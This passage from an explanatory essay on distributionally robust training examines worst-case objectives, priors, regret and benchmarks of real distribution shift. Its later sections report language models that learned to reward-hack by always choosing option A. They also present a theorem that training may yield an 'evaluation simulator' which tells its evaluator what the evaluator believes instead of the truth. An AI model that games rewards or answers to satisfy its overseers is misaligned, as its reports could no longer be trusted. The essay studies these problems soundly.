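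Ordinary training, done exactly, selects the model with the lowest average loss on P. If a wider set leads the developer to another model, that model does no better on P and generally does worse, as when a higher ceiling on one group's share made the speech recognizer 1.3 points worse. Premise 4 still needs the word "usually" for two reasons. The drop in average performance need not grow steadily with the set, because at full width all deterministic classifiers have the same worst-case loss and the ordinary one is as good a choice as any. Training on a finite sample also does not find the exact minimum, so a worst-case method can perform slightly better on average, as it did on the waterbird images.

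### A prior instead of a set

One objection is that the problem comes from counting each possible deployment distribution either fully or not at all. A developer could instead assign probabilities to the distributions, together called a prior, and choose the model with the lowest average loss under that prior. Far-fetched distributions would then have a small influence on the choice.

This is a real advantage, but a prior also leaves things out. Since L(θ, Q) is an average over situations, averaging it again over possible Qs gives the loss on a single blended distribution:

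w₁L(θ, Q₁) + … + w_mL(θ, Q_m) = L(θ, w₁Q₁ + … + w_mQ_m).

A developer who thinks it equally likely that 20% or 50% of the new patients will be over 70 should train as if the share were 35%. Until the developer can update this prior with data from the new hospital, using the prior is the same as ordinary training on one distribution the developer chose.

The guarantee for any particular hospital is weak. Suppose the model's average loss over the prior is 5%. A distribution with weight w contributes w times its loss to that average, so its loss is at most 5%/w. This bound is below 100% only if w exceeds 5%, and fewer than 20 distributions can have that much weight, even if the prior covers a million. Still, if the prior is right, the chance that the loss exceeds 50% is at most one in ten.

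A prior doesn't account for a disease that nobody has thought of, either. The developer can reserve some weight for "something else", but must then specify which diagnoses would be correct in that case. If all diagnoses are equally likely, every answer is equally good and the reserved weight has no effect on training. If some are more likely, the developer has made an assumption about the unknown disease.

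Wald accepted that the model with the lowest average loss is the best choice when a prior exists and the experimenter knows it, but thought that in many problems the prior does not exist or is unknown. For those cases he considered it generally reasonable to minimize the largest expected loss. He also proved that, under weak conditions, this minimax solution is the best on average under a least favourable prior, meaning the prior that makes the lowest achievable average loss as high as possible. In the speech example, that prior puts all its weight on the mixture at the ceiling. Choosing a set therefore also commits the developer to a prior, which is determined by the worst case and need not resemble anyone's beliefs.

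### Sets of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) take a position between the two in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They begin with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportion. A person wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people are indifferent between the colours in either urn, but prefer any bet on urn A to any bet on urn B. No single prior fits these choices, because it would have to give both black and red in urn B a probability below one half.

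A set of priors does fit them. Suppose the person thinks the share of black balls in urn B could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and judges each bet by its worst case. Then either bet on urn B is worth $40 on average, and either bet on urn A is worth $50. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices have this form when they meet standard consistency conditions and two further assumptions. First, mixing two options with the same sure prospect must not reverse a preference between them. Second, if a person is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them must be at least as good as either. The second assumption captures hedging. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds, just as the guessing classifier has the same error rate under every distribution.

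People whose choices meet these conditions act as if they had a utility scale and a closed, convex set of priors, and rated each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. Unless they are indifferent among all options, their preferences determine the set uniquely. The rule becomes ordinary expected utility when the set contains a single prior. If the set contains every possible prior, the rule rates each option only by its worst state of the world, which brings back premise 2.

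Kuhn and colleagues describe this theory as an underpinning of distributionally robust optimization. It supports the worst-case rule but does not help choose the set. The theorem, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, derives the set from a person's preferences. An engineer's preferences can be consistent and still treat certain hospitals as impossible, including one that later buys the model.

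Researchers in imprecise probability reach the same mathematics by starting from uncertain belief, which they represent by a convex set of distributions called a credal set. They then calculate the highest average of a quantity over that set. Chen and colleagues point out that this "upper expectation" is the same thing as the worst-case loss. In this field, the ε of the contamination formula can stand for the probability that a source of information is unreliable, so people could at least argue about its value.

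### Minimizing regret

Another objection is that worst-case training measures the wrong thing, because raw loss draws it to distributions that are hard for every model, like the group with bad cameras. Regret extends the remedy for groups to any distribution by subtracting the best achievable loss:

regret of θ on Q = L(θ, Q) − (lowest loss that any available model has on Q).

In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimizing the largest regret, which is the difference between what a person gets and what they could have got by knowing the true state of the world. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he called this quantity "loss" because "regret" seemed to him an emotional word. He considered this the only defensible reading of "loss" in contexts where Wald had meant negative income.

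Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, apply the criterion to learning and give a small example of what it repairs. A coin lands heads with an unknown probability μ between 1/2 and 1. The model predicts a number f, and its loss is the squared difference between f and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. The expected loss is

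(f − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The second term is noise that no prediction can remove, and the first is the regret. Minimizing worst-case loss leads to f = 1/2 because the fair coin is the noisiest, and this prediction has an expected loss of 1/4 for every coin in the set. If the coin always lands heads, predicting 1 would give zero loss, so the regret of f = 1/2 is 1/4. Minimizing worst-case regret leads to f = 3/4, the middle of the range, with a regret of at most 1/16. Its loss on the fair coin is somewhat higher, 0.3125 compared with 0.25 for f = 1/2, but its loss on the coin that always lands heads is only 0.0625. Agarwal and Zhang note that f = 1/2 still has the lower regret for μ below 5/8.

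Switching to regret does not remove the need to restrict the set. Suppose the set again contains every distribution over inputs and labels, and the developer can choose between at least two classifiers that sometimes disagree. Then for any classifier h, another available classifier g gives a different label on some input x. If all the probability is on x with the label g(x), h is always wrong and g is always right, so the regret of h is 100%.

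Agarwal and Zhang accordingly start from a given family of distributions, all of them reweightings of the training distribution in which no situation becomes more than B times as frequent. They prove that the learned model's regret on every member is, with high probability, at most

(the smallest worst-case regret any available model achieves) + (a term of order B/√n),

where n is the number of training examples and the second term also grows slowly with the complexity of the model class and the number of distributions in the family. More data shrink that term, but they do nothing to the first, which is small only if some single model is nearly the best choice throughout the family. A wider family can raise both. The new scanner stays outside the family at any B.

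Regret also has a weakness of its own, which another of their examples brings out. Three models have the following losses on two distributions (the original has a small unspecified amount where the table uses 0.01):

| Model | Loss on Q₁ | Loss on Q₂ | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimizing the largest loss picks model 3, and minimizing the largest regret picks model 2, which is barely better than model 3 on Q₁ and much worse on Q₂. Agarwal and Zhang consider model 3 arguably the right choice. The regret ranking of models 2 and 3 also depends on model 1, which neither criterion would select. If the developer deletes model 1, the best loss on Q₁ becomes 0.5, the largest regret of model 3 falls to 0.01, and minimizing regret picks model 3 too. Savage's own list of objections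 to the minimax rule includes its failure to put options in a simple order.

### Ordinary training without a set

Models trained in the ordinary way often perform well on data unlike their training examples, even though nobody specified an uncertainty set. This seems to count against the whole argument, since the developer made no assumption about shift.

Two worlds can have identical training data but differ in the right label for an input x that the data lack, with "healthy" right in one and "ill" right in the other. The same training procedure, with the same random choices, returns the same model in both worlds. The model therefore gives x the same label in both and is wrong in one of them. If it is right in the actual world, something other than the data favoured the right answer. Researchers call this the method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some models over others that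 fit the examples equally well. The bias comes from the network's design, the penalties, the starting values and the way the training algorithm searches.

A network that largely ignores where in an image a pattern appears will cope with a scanner that shifts every picture a few pixels to the left, but it may miss a condition whose only sign is an organ in an unusual position. The network is designed on the assumption that position matters little, which helps in the first case and hurts in the second. This kind of assumption can be written as a set. For any trained model θ and any tolerable loss b, the model is safe on the set of distributions Q for which L(θ, Q) ≤ b. Nobody chose that set, and its members can't be listed without testing.

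The objection is partly right. An unstated assumption can be better than a stated one, and decades of success with photographs and text suggest that common biases suit many ordinary shifts. Worst-case training also depends on these biases, since the networks of Sagawa and colleagues needed a strong regularization penalty to do well even on shifts inside their uncertainty set. But the evidence comes from shifts that people have already encountered, and it doesn't necessarily apply to how a system chooses between goals that its training data don't distinguish.

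### The case against the worst-case rule

Some critics accept that a developer must make an assumption but still reject the worst-case rule. Savage became one of them. His 1954 book promised to justify the standard statistical methods of the day using personal probability, meaning a person's own degrees of belief. In the preface he wrote in 1971, he admitted that he had not found the justification, and he placed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods. On a strict reading of his view, asking which action is best makes no sense without saying how probable the possible states of the world are.

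A worst-case criterion ignores how likely each distribution in the set is, so even a very unlikely one determines the decision if it is the worst. Suppose a hospital pharmacy has needed exactly 100 doses of an antidote every year. An unused dose costs 1 and a missing dose costs 200. The pharmacist allows for 1% contamination, meaning a 1% chance that demand could be anything from zero up to a ceiling. The order with the lowest worst-case cost is about 995 doses if the ceiling is 1,000, and about 9,950 if it is 10,000. Raising the ceiling makes the order ten times larger, even though the hospital's records are the same. A pharmacist who instead minimized expected cost, and gave demand above 1,000 a chance of one in 10,000, would order at most 1,000 doses under either ceiling, because each further dose would cost about 1 and save only about 0.02 on average.

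Without a ceiling, the worst-case cost is infinite for every order. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues use the data to find a "bulk" region that holds most of the probability, confine the arbitrary contamination to it, and bound what lies outside by a separate assumption about how heavy the tail is. In their tests on stock control, house prices and text classification, the resulting sets compared well with older worst-case methods. This approach makes the exclusion explicit and ties it to the training data. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, their formula can certify at most about 95.7% of the probability as lying in the bulk, and only for the training distribution.

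Ignoring how likely each shift is can be reasonable. Wald interpreted his problem as a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, which fits an attacker who looks for a model's mistakes and exploits them. It fits the weather or a change of patients badly, since neither is chosen to make the model fail. Fairness to the people who bear the result is another reason. A hospital that has installed the model may care little how it performs on average over all the hospitals that might have bought it. In both cases the rule is still sensitive to extreme members of the set, so a developer who adopts it must decide which shifts are too implausible to include as carefully as a Bayesian would choose a prior.

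## What real shifts show about choosing the set

A developer deciding which shifts are too implausible to include can look at past shifts. Any records of how models performed in new places or later years may show what kind of change to expect and how much.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built such a record from tables of US census and traffic data. In one task, a model uses nine facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. In others, it predicts whether someone has public health insurance, whether a taxi ride will last over half an hour, or whether a road accident will be severe. The researchers train models on data from one place, such as California, and test them on data from another, such as Puerto Rico. Each combination gives a pair of distributions,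 P for training and Q for deployment. The first version had 5 datasets, 22 methods and about 86,000 model configurations. The August 2025 version, renamed *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, has 8 datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations.

The methods include ordinary training of simple linear models, neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine many small decision trees. They also include worst-case training with several of the sets described above, such as χ² balls, subpopulations above a minimum share, and named groups. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers tried 200 configurations of each method per pair and kept the one that did best on held-out data from P. A developer with no data from the new place would have to choose the same way.

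### Dividing a loss of accuracy

To find out what kind of shift caused a loss, the researchers used a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. For a fixed model, let ℓ_P(x) be its average loss on input x when the right answers occur as they do under P, and ℓ_Q(x) the same under Q. Comparing the two makes sense only for inputs that occur in both places. The method therefore defines a shared distribution S over inputs, in which x has a probability proportional to

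p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is large only where both p(x) and q(x) are. The rise in loss from P to Q then splits into three terms:

(E_S[ℓ_P] − E_P[ℓ_P]) + (E_S[ℓ_Q] − E_S[ℓ_P]) + (E_Q[ℓ_Q] − E_S[ℓ_Q]).

The first term covers familiar but harder inputs becoming more common while the answers stay as in P. The second covers the conditional shift, where the inputs stay the same and the answers change. The third covers inputs that were rare or absent in training. The first and third together make up the covariate shift.

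In the hospital example, with invented error rates, the model errs on 4% of patients under 70 and 10% of those over 70 at the old hospital, and on 6% and 20% at the new one. The share of patients over 70 again rises from 20% to 50%, and the overall error rate rises from 5.2% to 13%. In the shared distribution, about 32% of patients are over 70. Moving from the old age mix to the shared one adds 0.7 percentage points at the old error rates, the change in error rates within age groups adds 4.5, and moving from the shared mix to the new one adds 2.6 at the new error rates. Conditional shift, the second term, therefore accounts for 58% of the rise.

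That share depends on which ages the method uses to compare the answers. Conditional shift would account for 46% of the rise if the old hospital's ages replaced S, and for 77% if the new hospital's ages did. The label "mostly conditional" is therefore reliable for a pair with a 90% share, but much less so for one with a 55% share.

In practice nobody knows p(x) and q(x), so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether an input came from P or Q. When the samples from P and Q are the same size, each example from P gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from Q, and each example from Q gets a weight proportional to the probability that it came from P. Computing ℓ_Q also requires correct labels for the examples from Q.

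### What the testbed found

Conditional shifts were the most common kind. In the 2023 version, Liu and colleagues illustrate this with selected pairs, using the best configuration of XGBoost, a tree ensemble. The last column gives the R² (1 is a perfect fit) of a straight line that predicts accuracy at the new place from accuracy at the old one, across all configurations of all methods.

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to conditional shift | Fit of the line |
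|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
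| Income, younger to older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last shift by changing the mix of ages within California, because few of the natural shifts were dominated by covariate shift.

The 2023 paper gives the share of mainly conditional pairs across the whole testbed as 80% in one place and 87.2% in another. It also uses 169 both for the number of all possible pairs and for the number with a loss above eight points, so neither percentage is exact. The pairs are also not independent, because 150 of the 169 come from three census tasks, each with one source state and 50 targets. The claim that conditional shifts are common in data of this kind seems well supported, but the percentage would probably differ with other tasks.

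In the 2025 version, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the way researchers chose its settings affected accuracy more than the uncertainty set or its radius did. The 2023 experiments could not separate these effects, because they ran the worst-case methods on neural networks while the strongest ordinary methods were tree ensembles. Namkoong's 2024 slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describe a separate analysis of 10,000 worst-case models that differed in model type, distance, radius and validation method. Model type mattered most, and the effect of the set was inconsistent across prediction tasks.

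The slides also suggest why. Namkoong found that the worst-case distribution a model trained on California had faced did not match the data of real states. Even California's own model had low accuracy on that distribution. In another test, the researchers trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball to predict public insurance. This protection against reweightings that no state resembled raised the lowest accuracy among 50 target states but greatly reduced accuracy over the states as a whole.

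*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), an independent comparison on 15 tasks, reports somewhat better results for robust methods. They narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new data, but were less accurate on the old data. The paper also found a roughly linear relation between accuracy on old and new data, which Liu and colleagues saw only where covariate shift dominated. The two benchmarks use different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Neither found that a generic set gave robustness without a drawback.

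### From California to Puerto Rico

In the income task, a model trained on 20,000 Californians predicted whether people earned over $50,000. It was right for 81.7% of people in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, a drop of 10.3 points. Almost nine tenths of the drop came from conditional shift, meaning that people with the same recorded facts had different chances of earning that much in the two places.

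To locate the change, Liu and colleagues fitted separate models to California and Puerto Rico and looked for the kinds of people on whom the models disagreed. These were mostly college-educated people in fields such as business, finance, law and education. Because these jobs depend on communication and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking, the researchers suspected that English ability was the missing variable. The census survey records it, but the standard version of the income dataset leaves it out. With English ability added, accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, a drop of only 2.1 points.

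An invented version shows why one column did what a larger radius could not. Suppose that among full-time business graduates, 70% of fluent English speakers earn over $50,000 and 30% of the others do, in both places. In California 95% of the group is fluent, and in Puerto Rico 25%. The error rates of three possible rules are:

| Prediction for the group | Errors in California | Errors in Puerto Rico |
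|---|---|---|
| "Over $50,000" for everyone | 32% | 60% |
| "Under $50,000" for everyone | 68% | 40% |
| "Over" for fluent speakers, "under" for the rest | 30% | 30% |

Without the language column, only the first two rules and random mixtures of them are available. Ordinary training in California picks the first. A set wide enough to include Puerto Rico's mix leads worst-case training to toss a coin between the two rules, which gives 50% errors in both places. The radius only moves the model along this trade-off, whereas the extra column removes it. Once the model sees English ability, the chance of a high income for each kind of person is the same in both places, and what remains is a covariate shift in which non-fluent speakers become 15 times as common. (The model can learn the right answer for them only because California has some.)

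In the real data, adding the column hardly changed accuracy in California. The developer would therefore have had little reason to add it based on results there, and could not have discovered from held-out Californian data that it was missing.

Knowing what caused one shift does not necessarily help with the next. Liu and colleagues also tried adding the language column for the move from California to South Dakota, where the original loss was nearly as large as for Puerto Rico, and found no significant improvement. They present the Puerto Rico case as a heuristic illustration, and note that their search for the affected group needs data from the new place, so it cannot run when that place is completely unknown.

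Data from the new place also helped with training and with choosing settings. Adding 250 examples from the affected group in Puerto Rico to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 picked at random from the whole island. Worst-case methods improved notably when the researchers chose the methods' settings using data from Puerto Rico rather than California. Evidence about the cause of a shift can also shape the set itself. In the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, the relation between income and public insurance changed most, and Namkoong describes sets that allow changes only in a few such variables. Accuracy varied a lot with the variables the researchers selected, so a developer who guesses the wrong ones may gain nothing.

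### Setting the radius from earlier shifts

Often the developer cannot identify the cause of a shift but can roughly estimate the size of past shifts. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses such estimates to adjust how cautious a model's answers are. The model returns a list of candidate answers that should contain the right one with a stated probability, say 95%. The underlying technique, conformal inference, holds back some examples, scores how implausible each right answer is under the model, and picks the cut-off that admits 95% of them. For a new input, the list contains every answer that scores below the cut-off.

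If the new distribution lies within a χ² ball of radius ρ around P, the lists can fall short by a calculable amount. When they contain the right answer with probability b under P, the lowest probability under any member of the ball is

b − √(ρ b(1 − b)),

provided this is not negative. The shift toward older patients had a χ²-divergence of 0.5625. With that radius and b = 95%, the worst case is about 79%. To guarantee 95%, the developer must pick a cut-off that admits about 99.6% of right answers under P, which makes the lists longer. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) states the general form of this guarantee: for any radius there is a stricter level at which the lists still miss no more often than intended.

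The remaining problem is choosing ρ. Cauchois and colleagues treat this as an essential part of their method and develop estimators of how much future shift to expect. They prove that the estimators are consistent, meaning that the estimates converge on the right value as data accumulate. They test the method on several large datasets, including new test images that other researchers collected to imitate CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard image collections.

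A simple version of the method uses earlier deployments directly. Suppose a company has installed its model at 19 hospitals and later learned the right diagnoses at each. For each hospital, it computes the smallest radius at which the adjusted lists would have contained the right diagnosis 95% of the time, and it uses the largest of these 19 values for the next hospital. If the 20 hospitals are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then each is equally likely to need the largest radius. The chance that the new hospital needs a larger radius than the other 19 is therefore at most 1 in 20.

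The company does not have to believe that the next hospital lies inside the ball. A new scanner puts the hospital outside a χ² ball of any radius, yet the lists may lose only a few points of coverage there, which a modest radius would have made up for. The protection now depends on the next hospital being similar to the earlier ones, and ρ only sets how long the lists are. If the next buyer is a children's clinic and the first 19 were general hospitals, exchangeability fails and the 1-in-20 figure no longer applies.

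A single radius also ignores the distinction that mattered most in the testbed, between changes in the inputs and changes in the answers given those inputs. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticizes the ball of Cauchois and colleagues for limiting the joint change in inputs and answers without separating the two, and proposes a finer treatment with improved efficiency. The distinction matters because a developer can often observe the new inputs before any answers arrive. If the scans at the new hospital show that patients are older, the developer can reweight the held-back examples to match and consider the worst case only for possible changes in diagnosis given the scan. The developer still has to choose a radius for those changes.

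Another option is to adjust to the shift as it happens instead of predicting its size. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* allows the distribution to change continuously. After each prediction, it tightens the lists if the last one contained the right answer and loosens them if it didn't. It needs no radius in advance, but it needs prompt and correct feedback, and early errors happen before it can react.

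### Whether tables are a special case

The testbed may exaggerate conditional shift, because rows in a table leave out much of the information that affects the answer, whereas annotators can name a bird from its photograph. Liu and colleagues also expect strong conditional shifts to be less likely in vision and language, unless the labels are very noisy, and they conjecture that missing columns cause the shifts in their own data. A set that holds the answer to each input fixed and varies the inputs is therefore a better starting assumption for images than for incomes.

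Even if the correct answer for each input stays fixed, the inputs can change in a huge number of ways. *WILDS* is a benchmark that includes tumour images from different hospitals, animal photographs from different camera traps, and satellite images from different times and places. It found that models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on shifted data, and that existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* found that pretraining on other data and training on altered copies of images often gave large gains, but the best method varied with the dataset and the shift. The objection therefore weakens the claim that conditional shift dominates everywhere, but not the finding that no generic choice works across shifts.

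Worst-case training has done well on images when developers could name what would change. In Sagawa and colleagues' waterbird network, for example, the groups captured exactly the link between bird and background that the test would break. Namkoong similarly describes the methods as useful when people can model the real shift succinctly.

Some language tasks differ from naming a bird because two people can send the same written request and need different replies. The request may not record what each person wants or knows, just as the census table without its language column leaves out relevant information.

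### What the evidence must contain

These methods all use past shifts to learn about the coming one, and most need outcomes from those past shifts. Without outcomes from the new source, a developer can detect a change in the inputs but not a conditional shift. In *Distributionally Robust Machine Learning with Multi-source Data*, Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) reduce this need by combining labelled data from several earlier sources with unlabelled data from the new one. Their method still needs outcomes from the earlier sources, and those sources must be informative about the new one.

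*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends worst-case training when the developer has not seen the new distribution, using the loss of customers as an example. This is a reasonable way to take uncertainty seriously, and a company that has watched customers leave in many earlier markets can base the uncertainty set on that history. A company without such a history can get a set from the same formula, but it cannot tell from its data whether the set is the right one.

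Past shifts are not enough to guide the choice of set if the shift at deployment is of a different kind. In the public insurance task, performance fell by 6.4 points when the model moved from 2010 to 2017 within New York, and conditional shift explained 13% of the drop. When it moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, performance fell by 16.5 points, and conditional shift explained 62%. A developer who had measured only shifts over time before moving the model to another state would have expected a much smaller loss and guarded mainly against changes in the inputs. Capable AI systems that take on new kinds of work may have no comparable past shifts.

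## Goals that training data cannot tell apart

Records of past shifts help a developer because the models' errors show what changed. Sometimes there are no such errors. If two goals call for the same actions in every recorded situation, a system with either goal gets the same results, so a developer cannot tell from the results which goal it has. Worst-case training has the same problem, and a larger radius often does not solve it.

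### Equal losses at any radius

A policy is a rule that picks an agent's actions from what it observes. Let π pursue the intended goal and π′ a proxy goal. Let ℓ(π, z) be the loss of π in situation z, which in a game is a whole level. Assume that

1. every distribution in U(P) gives probability zero to situations outside the support of P, and
2. π and π′ act alike in every situation in the support of P.

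Because the policies act alike there, ℓ(π, z) = ℓ(π′, z) for every z in the support. The average loss under any Q in U(P) involves only those situations, so

L(π, Q) = Σ q(z) ℓ(π, z) = Σ q(z) ℓ(π′, z) = L(π′, Q).

The two policies have the same loss on every member of the set, so their worst-case losses are equal. The proof does not use the radius, so it covers χ² and KL balls of any size, caps on reweighting, named groups and covariate-only sets. The result also holds for regret, which subtracts the same amount from both losses.

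If the two losses differ slightly, by at most ε in each situation, the worst-case losses also differ by at most ε.

Training on a finite sample makes ties more common, because a ball centred on the sample contains only reweightings of the sampled situations. Suppose one level in 10,000 separates the two goals. A sample of 10,000 levels contains no such level with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The policies then tie on the sample even though they would not tie under P.

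The intended policy ties with the proxy policy as a best solution, and training may well return it. Worst-case training might affect which of the two a network learns, since it gives some levels more weight and so changes what the network learns first. But the objective gives no reason to expect this to favour the intended goal.

### When the proxy goal is easier

The second assumption fails for real systems, because even a system that pursues the intended goal makes mistakes. An experiment with language models shows what can happen when it fails. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and always put the right answer at option A. They trained ten small open models on these questions by reinforcement learning,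 with one reward for the right option and another for the right format. The reward for the right option was always accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

On 135 new problems with shuffled options, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got about 26% right and chose A 99% of the time, while its control got about 67% right. The accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%. Larger models from one family kept high accuracy under the same reward. The strength of the shortcut also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

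Several models could still do the mathematics. In about 66% of cases, the 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning supported the right answer but the model picked a wrong option, as judged by a second language model. A stricter check, which looked for the right number in the reasoning, gave 19%. Both figures are far above the control's.

A model that solves two thirds of the problems earns less reward here than one that always chooses A, so the reward favours the shortcut until the model can solve nearly everything. Mishra and colleagues used an ordinary training objective, but the proof suggests that a worst-case objective would favour the shortcut more strongly if its uncertainty set allowed any third of the questions to become the whole distribution. The imperfect solver's worst-case loss would then be close to 100%, while always choosing A has zero loss on every reweighting of the training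 questions.

Further training with shuffled options did not always remove the shortcut. The 3-billion-parameter model had recovered after 200 more steps, but two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter models still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions, a subject that neither round of training had covered.

### Rare situations that separate the goals

Suppose the training distribution does contain situations where the proxy policy and the intended policy act differently, but they make up only one in every 10,000. The proxy policy has loss 1 in these situations and the intended policy has loss 0. Minimizing average loss exactly would select the intended policy, but only by a margin of 0.0001. A training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible loss may return either policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that such approximate training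 can result in goal misgeneralization when it maximizes average reward, but not when it minimizes the largest expected regret.

Worst-case training can widen the gap by giving more weight to situations that distinguish the goals. If these situations made up a tenth of the worst-case distribution, the gap would be 0.1. This requires a radius large enough to include such a distribution.

Let D be the distinguishing situations, p = 0.0001 their share under P, and s = 0.1 the share wanted under Q. The cheapest way to reach s is to multiply all of D by one factor and everything else by another, because f is convex and replacing unequal factors within a group by their average cannot increase the divergence. The factors are s/p = 1,000 inside D and (1 − s)/(1 − p), about 0.90, outside it. The cost under each measure is as follows:

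- A cap on reweighting must allow a factor of 1,000, which means α = 0.001.
- The χ²-divergence is (s − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = 0.0999² / 0.00009999, or about 99.8.
- The KL divergence is s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p)) = 0.691 − 0.095, or about 0.60.

The three numbers aren't comparable, since each measure has its own scale. To compare the sets, one can ask how far each would allow another group of situations to grow. The same formulas, solved for s, give the largest possible share:

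| Group's share in training | Reweighting factor up to 1,000 | χ² radius 99.8 | KL radius 0.596 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 32% | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 54% |

The cap allows any 0.1% of the training data to become the entire deployment distribution, and the χ² ball allows any 1% to do so. The KL ball is much tighter, but it still allows a group that makes up 1% of the training data to become a quarter of the deployment distribution.

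These other reweightings can hide the situations that distinguish the two policies. Suppose 1% of training levels are impossible, so that every policy has loss 1 on them. Under the cap or the χ² ball, the worst distribution for either policy consists entirely of impossible levels. Both policies then tie with a worst-case loss of 1, even though the set contains the distribution that separates them. Under the KL ball, the worst distribution raises the share of levels each policy fails from about 1% to about 25%, and the proxy policy is worse by only 0.07 percentage points. That is seven times the gap in ordinary training, not the thousandfold gain that the calculation suggested. Using regret instead of loss would stop impossible levels from hiding the difference, but not levels where the recorded reward is wrong.

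A developer who knows which situations separate the goals can avoid this by making those situations a named group or adding more of them to the training data. A large radius is meant to have the same effect when the developer doesn't know those situations, but it has the drawback of also guarding against every other rare group.

The number of examples matters too. If one level in 10,000 distinguishes the proxy goal from the intended one, a sample of 100,000 levels, as in the CoinRun experiments, would contain about ten such levels. A worst distribution that puts a tenth of its weight on them gives each about 1%. A large network could memorize those ten levels and keep the proxy goal everywhere else, much as the networks of Sagawa and colleagues memorized the few birds on unusual backgrounds.

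### Shifts as changes to a mechanism

The argument so far has concerned sets that stay within the support of P. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes a more general argument. It describes an environment by a causal model, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities once its direct causes are known. A shift is an intervention that replaces the rule for one or more variables and leaves the other rules alone. If an AI system answers questions about weather reports, a move to hotter countries replaces the rule for temperature, say from a mean of 10°C to a mean of 20°C. In CoinRun, moving the coin replaces the rule for its position but leaves the monsters, the physics and the reward unchanged.

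This description allows shifts that leave the support of P. The training distributions then form a set S of interventions, and an agent maps each intervention to a policy. The agent is robustly capable on S if the policy it gives for each intervention in S is optimal under that intervention. If a proxy goal has exactly the same optimal policies as the training objective for every intervention in S, the paper calls the environment ambiguous between the two.

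Lemma 1, outlined earlier, concerns a proxy of this kind that leads to very bad results under some intervention outside S. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere is robustly capable on S, so a training process that may return any agent robustly capable on S may return this one.

The lemma involves neither the support of P nor any measure of distance. Taking the worst case over S would not distinguish the two goals, because the agent is already optimal on each member of S. Extending the set beyond the support therefore distinguishes them only if it adds an intervention under which they require different actions.

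### Answers that satisfy the evaluator

The paper's main result applies the lemma to honesty. Suppose developers train a system to say whether a piece of code is correct, and a human engineer judges its answers. The developers hope the system will report its own best guess, but it might instead learn to predict the engineer's verdict. The paper calls such a system an evaluation simulator. On code that the engineer judges correctly, both ways of answering give the same result.

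Theorem 5.2 has four premises:

1. Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator's best guess is right in every training distribution.
3. Under some shift outside training, it is wrong.
4. Training is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

Training may return the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof takes "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator would believe" as the two objectives. They agree throughout training because the evaluator is always correct during training, but they diverge under a shift that makes the evaluator err, for instance to code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. The result then follows from Lemma 1.

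An evaluator almost certainly makes some mistakes, since a human judge who could check every answer a system might give would have little need of the system. Assuming perfect training feedback is therefore unrealistic, but relaxing this assumption does not generally help the developer. Theorem 5.1 in the same paper shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the mistakes are random, they do less damage, and honesty may remain the agent's best policy.

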